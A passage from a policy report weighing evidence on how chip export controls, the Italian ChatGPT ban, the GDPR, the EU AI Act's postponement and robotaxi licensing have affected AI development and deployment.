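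Stockpiles have also delayed the effect of the controls. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Epoch AI expects the remaining stock to run out this year, so rules from 2022 to 2024 may only now be having their full effect on Chinese chip production.

### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in chips. IFP estimates that Chinese models are about 6.5 months behind American ones, although the US has roughly 16 times as much compute for training. That lag is equivalent to about 7.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, only slightly more than the uncertainty interval for a single leading model.

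Recorded Future (2025), a security research company, had earlier estimated the lag at three to six months. The two estimates use different methods, so the lag may have held steady or grown slightly. The measured lag also depends on when companies release their models. If an American laboratory holds back a finished model for safety tests, the measured lag shrinks without any Chinese progress.

The gap looks smaller still in public preference votes. On the Arena website, people compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under the usual formula for such ratings, that 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports the lead as 2.7%, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. In February 2025, just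 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, the lead was 5 points.

Most Arena votes concern ordinary requests that many models handle well, so harder tests can show a wider gap. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the strongest Chinese models, in July 2026. A joint American and British assessment found it well below the newest American models at cyber tasks. A laboratory that wants a helpful chatbot and a government worried about hacking could reasonably draw opposite conclusions about how close the race is.

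### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

DeepSeek is the main example used to support the view that the controls backfired. It reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours. Meta used about 31 million H100 GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 matched or beat on many tests. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as innovation under constraint. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) make a similar argument in *Whack-a-Chip* about Tencent, which used H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model.

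Some of DeepSeek's engineering was clearly a response to the export controls. The H800 had slow links to other chips, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. Rosenberg expected bottlenecks to attract this kind of effort. But much of the saving in compute came from a design that uses only a small part of the network for each word. Western companies had already used such designs, which appeal to anyone who pays for compute.

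V3 also provides little evidence about the stricter rules that came later. The chips used to train it calculated as fast as H100s, and Nvidia could sell them legally until October 2023. According to Jacobs, DeepSeek had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the latest bans. V3's success shows what a very good laboratory could do with about two thousand nearly first-rate chips.

Limited money may also explain the Chinese focus on efficiency. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, attributes it to tighter financing as well as export restrictions. Kyle Chan also lists capital alongside compute in written testimony to a US House committee. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that America's five biggest cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese ones.

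Yet the same companies tried to buy far more chips than either government would allow. Besides the orders for 2 million H200s, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to send another 1.12 million to their own data centres in Southeast Asia. US officials returned the applications without a decision. Buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, as developers do in the queue for the Texas grid. But orders worth more than half of those four companies' projected annual investment are hard to explain if money was the only limit.

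### What Chinese laboratories say about the shortage

Leaders of Chinese AI labs have mostly described the chip shortage as a handicap. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that bans on advanced chips were a problem for the company, but money never had been. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote enormous amounts to next-generation research.

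Executives who blame chips also excuse their own companies for being behind, so their claims need support from the companies' actions. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's attempt to use Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, has found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories used Blackwell chips, which those laboratories could only rent or smuggle. Companies that could do equally well with fewer or weaker chips would have little reason to do either.

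Anthropic agrees that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back, and argues that the US and its allies could secure a 12-to-24-month lead by closing the remaining loopholes. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its forecast deserves some scepticism.

Scarcity can make a laboratory more efficient and still slow it down. Suppose export controls leave a laboratory with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have bought, and the shortage pushes it to become twice as efficient. Its effective compute is still half of what it would have been. To break even, the laboratory would need a fourfold efficiency gain that it wouldn't have made with more chips. DeepSeek and Tencent became more efficient, but their examples don't show that the gains were large enough to make up for the lost compute.

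### Why a steady lag fits both accounts

If Chinese models stay about six months behind, China is advancing as fast as the US with a fraction of the compute. Supporters of the efficiency argument can cite this as proof that the controls failed, while those who favor the controls can reply that the lag would have disappeared without them. Both claims depend on how Chinese models would have progressed without the controls, which is unknown.

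Imitation could also produce a steady lag by itself. Suppose a Chinese laboratory needs six months to reproduce each American advance from published papers, leaked details and the American model's answers. It will stay six months behind however many chips it has, provided it has enough to reproduce the advance. A chip shortage would become visible only if it prevented copying or if the laboratory tried to take the lead.

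The most disputed form of imitation is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. IFP estimates that America's compute advantage would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half. American accusers claim that Moonshot relied on distillation, which China's embassy called unfounded. If IFP is right, Chinese laboratories have benefited indirectly from the American chips used to produce the outputs they train on. In that case, the 6.5-month lag is a poor guide to how well anyone could do with scarce compute and no leader to learn from.

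The 13-month figure is a modelled estimate, and nobody has observed a Chinese laboratory that couldn't distil. It also implies that compute matters less than the size of the gap suggests. At fourfold growth a year, a 16-fold advantage in training compute equals two years of growth. On IFP's figures, that two-year lead in compute gives a capability lead of 13 months at most, and about half that in practice.

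Copying can't replace the chips that a company needs to serve its users, so a shortage should limit deployment more than capability. The evidence for this is mixed. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. But that doesn't prove that few people use their models, because the firms charge less, and anyone can download many of the models and run them on other chips. Chinese models also often lead in the amount of text processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

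Statistical studies of companies could in principle separate these effects. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies, in which those affected by export controls increased their research spending and filed more patents. The paper concludes that the controls may have made them stronger. But governments often subsidise research after supplies are cut off, and patent counts don't measure whether the inventions work. Chip companies can also gain from a shortage that hurts AI laboratories, as Huawei's sales show. A more informative study would compare Chinese research groups that relied heavily on restricted chips with similar groups that needed little compute, before and after October 2023, and track the quality of their models as well as their patents.

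### The new limit on rented chips

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that may provide a better test of scarcity. It requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that rents Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing, and gives existing providers 90 days to comply. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up about a fifth of China's total compute and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. That third equals about 1.2 million H100s, roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

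In ChinaTalk's model, each 10% of this rented compute that the rule actually removes delays China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Removing half would therefore delay it by about six months. ChinaTalk expects the delay in capability to be shorter. If the proportions implied by IFP's figures held, a six-month delay in compute would set Chinese models back by one and a half to three months. A change that small could easily fail to show up in the capability index.

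The rule may also remove much less than half. It exempts chips used only for commercial recommendations, such as choosing which videos to show. Most of the tracked capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, and the company that runs the two largest sites there gets 69% of its revenue from a single customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. If officials accept that most of the chips at those sites are used to recommend videos, those chips could stay in use. Chinese companies can also still rent from data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects officials to close that gap. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who expects a big shift even if enforcement is half-hearted.

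*Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) reports, citing ABC News, that several Chinese laboratories are lengthening the time between releases from six months to a year or more. That account appeared less than three weeks after the rule, so it can only describe plans or an earlier slowdown. Existing providers have until February 2027 to obtain licences or drop their Chinese customers, and models trained without the rented chips will take months longer to appear.

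## Before-and-after studies of bans and data rules in Europe

The chip controls affected all of China at once, so nobody can observe how its laboratories would have done without them. Europe allows clearer comparisons. In 2023 Italy lost access to ChatGPT overnight while its neighbours kept it, and in 2018 a strict data law, the GDPR, began to apply to European firms but not to most of their American counterparts. Both cases provide evidence mainly about deployment, because neither stopped laboratories elsewhere from training better models.

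Researchers usually analyse such events using difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian developers publish 50 programs a week before a ban and 48 during it, while French developers, who face no ban, go from 40 to 44. The method subtracts the French change from the Italian one, −2 − 4, and estimates a loss of six programs a week. Looking only at Italy would put the loss at two, and comparing the countries only during the ban would show no loss, since the Italians still publish more. The method assumes that Italian output would also have risen by four without the ban. Nobody can check this directly, but it is more plausible if output in the two countries had changed by similar amounts before the ban.

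### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 OpenAI cut off ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses. Italy's data protection authority had found no legal basis for the company's mass collection of personal data to train its models. Earlier that month, a security flaw had let some users see others' chat histories. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. The ban came without warning and for reasons unrelated to the Italian economy, which makes it a good natural experiment.

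Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 1,800 GitHub users in Italy with 6,400 in Austria and France. They reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. That figure covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Their chance of publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.4%. Judging by the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Broader measures of these users' activity showed no significant change, and users without an affiliation showed no effect.

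Many Italians tried to get around the ban. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's 100-point scale. Over the week, about 9% more people than expected used hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that developers produced less because they spent time regaining access to ChatGPT. If so, the two-day drop in output reflects the sudden interruption more than the value of the tool.

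Kreitmeir and Raschky no longer found the headline result in their revised paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used data on more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days before the ban and four after. They found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users (those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later) became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted a larger share of their changes. Experienced users closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests), although this evidence weakens after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

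ChatGPT may have been misleading beginners with wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong. But they can't rule out that ChatGPT simply distracted beginners, and account age is a crude measure of experience.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it ended. Losing ChatGPT reduced a combined measure of new projects, commits and pull requests by 6.4%, mostly among beginners. It also reduced developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. These averages include developers who never used ChatGPT. If a fifth of the developers relied on it, the 6.4% drop would mean an average drop of about 32% among those who did.

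Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to judge work that goes through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. That is reasonable, but a longer period also includes more unrelated events. During the ban, Italy had a public holiday on 25 April that France didn't, and in the four weeks after access returned, France had two holidays that Italy didn't. One day is about 5% of a month's work, so an estimate that didn't allow for holidays could show Italian output falling relative to France during the ban and recovering afterwards, even if ChatGPT made no difference.

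Share prices suggest much larger losses. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, matched 228 listed Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in Europe. They classed information and professional services as the industries most exposed to AI. Over the month of the ban, shares of Italian firms in those industries did about 9% worse than the comparison would predict. Small and young firms also did worse than large and old ones. The Italian market as a whole didn't move significantly.

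A month without ChatGPT can't plausibly have cost these firms 9% of their value directly. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, a whole month's profit is only about 0.6% of its value. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules to come. Prices didn't noticeably recover in the two months after access returned, which could reflect a lasting worry about regulation or an unrelated problem in those industries.

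The evidence on financial analysts is more convincing because it compares people who cover the same company. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same firms. The gap was larger for analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use.

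These findings are weak evidence of what a long restriction would do now. The ban lasted four weeks, people could evade it with a VPN, and it covered an early chatbot that often got code wrong. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, stayed available throughout. Developers now hand whole features to coding agents, so losing them suddenly would interrupt far more of their work. But if a restriction lasted a year, firms would have time to switch suppliers or run an open model themselves.

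### The cost of the EU's data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been in force long enough for researchers to study more than a few days of disruption. The European Union passed it in 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. Firms need a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data, and they must keep the data secure and let people see, correct or delete it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever is larger.

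Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) give the most alarming estimate in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps each quarter then fell by 47%. The missing apps weren't all worthless, because it is hard to predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the total. Using a model of the market, Janßen and colleagues calculate that consumers would eventually get 32% less benefit from apps.

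Their study has no untreated group, because the law covers any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google was the main cause of the disappearances. It had announced new technical requirements in December 2017 and was clearing out old, copied and low-quality apps for the first time in its store's ten-year history. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. The number of apps in Apple's App Store, where developers faced the same law but no such clear-out, fell about 3% between the second and third quarters, from 2.03 million to 1.96 million.

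Janßen and colleagues had judged that changes in Google's policies came too early or too late to explain the drop, but the Oxford researchers say that Janßen's team missed the clear-out. The law probably did remove some apps. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey left out developers who had quit altogether, but its results still suggest that an effect of a third is too large.

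Data from cloud computing allow a better comparison. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used seven years of records from a global cloud provider to compare firms that operated only within the EU with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computation than they would have if they had kept pace with the American firms.

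Computation fell too because firms can't easily use it in place of data. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between data and computation is 0.32 in manufacturing and 0.44 in software, which makes the two strong complements. They infer how much the law raised the cost of data from how firms changed their use of both.

| Industry | Rise in cost of data | Rise in total production cost |
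|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The total rises so little because data make up less than a quarter of firms' combined spending on data and computation, which is itself a small part of most firms' costs. Across all the EU firms in these industries, the increase still comes to about €18 billion a year. The estimate omits multinationals and any loss of innovation. It cannot count any companies that the law stopped people from founding, because they would not appear in a cloud provider's records.

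Jia and colleagues (2021), whom Demirer and colleagues cite, found that the GDPR reduced venture investment in EU technology start-ups relative to the United States. Some of the missing investment may have gone to American start-ups instead, or been delayed until investors saw how regulators interpreted the law.

### What Europeans gained in privacy

These costs have to be weighed against any gain in privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the app study found apps became less intrusive, although Janßen and colleagues note that part of the decline in intrusiveness continued an earlier trend. Other studies found that websites used fewer tracking tools. By April 2022, European authorities had issued more than 1,000 fines, totalling over €1.6 billion.

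Some of the losses these studies measure are effects the law was meant to have. A firm that stores 26% less data has less that can be stolen, and a privacy law may be meant to remove apps that can't survive without selling their users' data. The estimated 32% loss to consumers counts the missing apps but not the greater privacy in the remaining ones. Economists find the value of that privacy hard to measure because people often say they care about privacy but give their data away for very little. The studies can therefore show that the law caused losses in some areas, but not whether it left Europeans worse off overall.

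### AI products that reached Europe late

Companies have often released AI products later in Europe than elsewhere. The last column gives the law that the company or a regulator linked to the delay.

| Product | First release | EU release | Gap | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | GDPR |
| Claude (chatbot) | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | None named |
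| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | GDPR |
| Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Licence excludes EU developers | – | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Digital Markets Act |
| Sora (video generator) | December 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months | None named |
| Live translation on AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months | Digital Markets Act |

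None of these companies named the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, as the main reason. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, after most of the products had been released. The GDPR mattered because chatbots are trained on personal data. Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Google and Meta in the EU, delayed Bard's launch in June 2023 until Google supplied more information. A year later it asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta then postponed the launch of its assistant.

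The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology platforms, requires Apple to let other companies' products work with the iPhone's features as well as its own do. Apple said this could compromise its users' privacy and security. Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac from October 2024 if they set it to American English. This supports the claim that the Digital Markets Act caused the delay, because the act covers the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, while the GDPR applies to both.

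That comparison can't show whether Apple needed five months to comply or used the delay to put pressure on the EU. A company that wants a law changed benefits when its customers notice what they are missing. In June 2024 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the delay amounted to an admission that Apple was limiting competition. In September 2025 Apple listed the features Europeans lacked and called for the law's repeal. It released live translation in Europe three months later, although the law was still in force.

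Meta's case also looks partly like bargaining. In July 2024 it told Axios that it would keep its upcoming image-reading models out of the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable, and said its concern was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Yet it planned to release them in the United Kingdom, which had kept nearly the same law after leaving the EU. Meta said it faced less uncertainty there. If that is true, how officials apply a data law can matter more to a launch than how the law is worded. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a more open threat in May 2023, when he said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave.

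Regulation did not cause all the gaps in the table. Companies often introduce products country by country because of languages, server capacity or local partners. Sora was also missing at first from the United Kingdom and Switzerland, where the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act don't apply. The table also leaves out the many models that companies released in Europe and America on the same day. But the pattern is fairly clear for products that regulators or companies tied to a specific law. The law mostly delayed Europeans' access by several months, and the wait usually ended when the company changed its product or reached an understanding with the regulator, while the law stayed in place.

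### The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties

In 2026 the EU eased a constraint in the AI Act before it took effect. The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Bans on a few practices, such as social scoring, began in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The most demanding part covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Their providers must manage risks, keep detailed records and make sure people can oversee the system.

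The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 as part of the Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the final version took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
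| AI in products under EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The Omnibus also added a constraint, a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026.

The Commission's most convincing reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and several countries hadn't yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. A firm can't test its hiring software against a standard that doesn't exist. This is a good argument for waiting until the standards are ready, but it isn't evidence of whether the duties themselves would slow AI down.

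The economic evidence was weaker. The Commission estimated that the whole digital package, including the AI delay, would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Demirer and colleagues estimated that the GDPR costs more than three times that amount every year. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. Their letter is evidence only of what they wanted, much like the survey answers of firms that blame unclear law for not using AI.

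Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's competitiveness shaped the debate, also called for a pause. In a speech in September 2025, he cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20%. That is close to the 22% average that Demirer and colleagues find, but they estimate that total production costs rose by well under 1%. Because data is only one input, a claim about Europe's ability to compete needs to be based on total production costs, plus some estimate of lost innovation.

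Civil-rights groups opposed the package as a retreat from people's digital rights. Job applicants must now wait 16 months longer for the Act's protections against systems that wrongly reject them, although the GDPR and anti-discrimination laws still apply. The Commission's savings figures do not include any harm caused by this delay.

It is too early to see any effect on investment or launches. The high-risk duties had never applied, so the delay left companies in the same legal position as before, and any benefit would come from preventing a slowdown. Many companies had also expected the postponement since November 2025 or earlier, so comparing the months before and after July 2026 would miss decisions they had already made. Any rise in European AI investment this autumn would be hard to separate from the worldwide boom.

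The postponement is unlikely to speed up releases of chatbots and phone features, because the GDPR and the Digital Markets Act caused most of those delays. The duties for general-purpose models also remain in force. An effect is more likely in hiring or credit software, but a company that designs such a product now will probably still be selling it in December 2027, so it has to plan for the rules anyway. Companies that would otherwise have had to rebuild an existing product in a hurry benefit most from the postponement.

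Researchers could test this by comparing new hiring and credit software in the EU with business software that the high-risk rules don't cover, before and after the November 2025 proposal. If the gap between the two narrowed in the EU but not in the United States, the postponement would be a plausible cause. They would need at least a year or two of data, and by then the new deadline will be close enough to affect companies' plans again.

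## Driverless cars and medical AI under licensing rules

Most of the European rules set conditions on products that companies could otherwise sell freely, but driverless taxis and many kinds of medical software need permission first. Authorities have granted it on known dates and only in some places, so researchers can study what companies did after receiving it. Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, went from about 10,000 paid rides a week in 2023 to more than 500,000 in 2026. Use of most medical AI tools with federal clearance has grown far less.

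### Who licenses a driverless car

In the United States, the federal government regulates the vehicle and the states regulate who or what may drive it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, mirrors, airbags and other equipment, and manufacturers certify that their cars comply. No federal standard covers how well the software drives, as NHTSA acknowledged in a ruling quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). Waymo's current taxis have steering wheels and pedals, so they don't need a federal exemption.

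California requires driverless car companies to get permits from two bodies. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars may drive without a human driver, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. Cities there have little say. San Francisco officials opposed the expansion of Waymo and its rival Cruise in August 2023, and the commission approved it anyway. New York City has more power, because it issues its own test permits and taxi licences.

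### Waymo's permits and its growth

| Date | Permit or event | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Driverless rides open to the public near Phoenix, Arizona | Not published |
| August 2023 | California allows paid driverless rides across San Francisco | About 10,000 |
| March 2024 | California adds Los Angeles and the area south of San Francisco | 50,000 by May |
| April 2025 | Service in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin | 250,000 |
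| First half of 2026 | Service in ten US cities | More than 500,000 |
| November 2026 | Service in 15 US cities; California closes its freeways to Waymo | More than 500,000 |

Until August 2023, licensing was the main limit on Waymo's service in San Francisco. The company was already giving free driverless rides there but wasn't allowed to charge for them. Over the next two years, rides grew mostly in cities where Waymo already had permission, so the pace depended on how fast it could add cars, depots and mapped streets. In 2026, its 3,871 cars averaged about 130 paid rides each per week. Doubling the number of rides would take thousands more cars unless each car gave more rides.

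Permission to enter more cities evidently doesn't fill Waymo's cars. Early in 2026 the company planned to reach more than 20 cities and one million weekly rides by the end of the year, according to Newsmax's *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion* (2026). By November it had added five cities since the summer but still reported "over half a million" weekly rides. That figure is a minimum, so rides may have grown somewhat. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that weekly rides in California reached a record 357,000 in September after a slow summer, but that nearly half of the miles Waymo drove had no passenger.

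If Waymo's national total was close to 500,000 rides, about 70% of them were in California, which has some of the country's most demanding rules. Arizona and Texas let companies start with far less paperwork. Strict licensing therefore needn't prevent a large service, provided that companies can find out what they have to do to get a licence.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, received permission for paid rides with nobody at the wheel in parts of Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, a year before Waymo got it for all of San Francisco. Chinese city governments can open their streets with less public argument, but Baidu's earlier permit did not lead to mass service sooner. Its driverless rides passed 250,000 a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. The comparison is loose, since Waymo had already spent years operating in Arizona and fares in Wuhan were much lower.

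### New York, Boston and Washington

New York State requires a licensed driver with a hand on the wheel. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed in January 2026 to allow robotaxis outside New York City, but withdrew the plan a month later because it lacked support in the legislature. WSKG's *In reversal, Hochul says no way on Waymo outside New York City* (2026) reports that Waymo had been lobbying in New York since at least 2019 and had permission to test eight cars in the city, with people at the wheel. In *New York City has defeated Waymo*, Popa (2026) attributes the result to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions.

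Boston's dispute began at an earlier stage, when Waymo mapped the city's streets with human drivers in 2025. City councillors responded by proposing to require a human safety operator in every car. On 12 November 2026, a council committee in Washington, D.C., rejected a bill to allow robotaxis, after Waymo had tested there with human drivers for more than two years. The bill would have allowed a total of up to 800 vehicles, with service starting by 2028. According to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, the bill's opponents wanted stronger protection for workers and more preparation for motorcades and protests.

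The law is clearly holding Waymo back in these cities. Snow is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Waymo opened to the public in Denver in September. But the bans reduce Waymo's trips nationally by less than the size of these markets suggests. New Yorkers take roughly 800,000 taxi and ride-hailing trips a day, more than Waymo provides across the country in a week. If Waymo had moved 1,000 cars to New York, they would have provided about 130,000 passenger trips a week at its average rate, and other cities would have lost about as many. The bans will reduce the national total by more once Waymo has more cars than it can use in the cities that allow them.

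Concerns about safety and jobs are hard to separate in these disputes. In Virginia, where a bill to allow driverless cars stalled this year, a senator told WVTF that she wanted more data before supporting one (*Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet*, 2026). More data could change her vote, but it wouldn't address the concerns of a taxi driver who opposes the cars because they work well enough to replace him.

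### Cruise and the freeway ban

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It judged the cars unsafe and said the company had not shown officials the footage of the dragging.

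Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. It resumed some driving in other states with people at the wheel. But its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand in an increasingly competitive market.

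The accident started the delay, which became permanent partly because Cruise had also lost the regulator's trust and General Motors was no longer willing to bear the cost. Waymo meanwhile kept its permits in the same city, and its rides grew about fivefold within a year. The accident therefore did not stop driverless taxis in California, though it removed a competitor that might have added many more.

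Waymo's setback in 2026 was more clearly technical. The company began freeway rides in California in November 2025. In May 2026, seven of its cars drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, so it paused freeway service, recalled its fleet for a software update and resumed in July. On 5 November three cars entered another construction closure, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November the DMV barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways until the company shows it has fixed the problem.

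Waymo also restricted freeway rides in its other markets, where it had no such order. It may have been protecting its reputation, but it had also paused voluntarily in May, so a more lenient DMV might have saved it only a little time. The ban is also much narrower than the suspension of Cruise, because Waymo can still operate on ordinary streets. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) notes that new state rules from April let the DMV restrict particular operations.

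### What the crash records can support

The argument for licensing robotaxis faster is that they prevent injuries. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, there would have been about 26 injury claims over that distance, but the robotaxis had two. Even if a robotaxi had to drive two miles, one of them empty, to replace each mile of human driving, injury claims would still fall by about 85%.

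Waymo helped produce that comparison, and it provides little evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. The claims also came mostly from ordinary streets, so they can't show how well the cars handle freeways.

Some failures don't lead to insurance claims. None of the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 in November caused a collision. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency workers. The agency had recorded cars that blocked ambulances or drove into emergency scenes. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance, the harm may never appear in the robotaxi's crash record. The evidence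 for faster approval is therefore good on ordinary streets but still thin on freeways, and regulators have reason to treat the two differently.

### Federal exemptions and bills

In July 2026 NHTSA granted its first commercial robotaxi exemption to Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals. The agency waived parts of eight vehicle standards until July 2028, on the condition that it can adjust where and how the vehicles operate (NHTSA, 2026). Zoox may deploy 2,500 vehicles a year, but its fleet had only 105, so the cap won't limit it for some time. Zoox also still needs state permits. Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* notes that federal rules don't yet override state ones. NHTSA is also funding a three-year project to develop the first national performance standards.

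The SELF DRIVE Act would go much further by setting federal safety standards, overriding state laws on driverless cars and allowing cars without manual controls. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February, after its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support. Legislation on driverless trucks has met less opposition in Congress. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a transport bill that would require manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. The bill passed in committee by 62 votes to 2.

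Neither bill had become law by November. Overriding state law would probably matter more than further exemptions, because it might open New York and Boston to driverless cars. The effect would depend on which traffic rules the states kept.

### Who pays after a crash

In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, Carney (2026) calls the injury-law industry the biggest obstacle to driverless cars. The claim has some logic, since fewer crashes mean fewer lawsuits. But liability hasn't visibly held Waymo back in the cities that license it. The company controls its fleet, can insure it and can spread the cost of a crash over millions of rides.

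Liability is harder to assign when a manufacturer sells cars to the public, because the owner, the manufacturer and the software may each be partly at fault. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, although it found the driver mostly to blame. A company that expects such verdicts may keep the driver legally responsible for longer than the technology requires.

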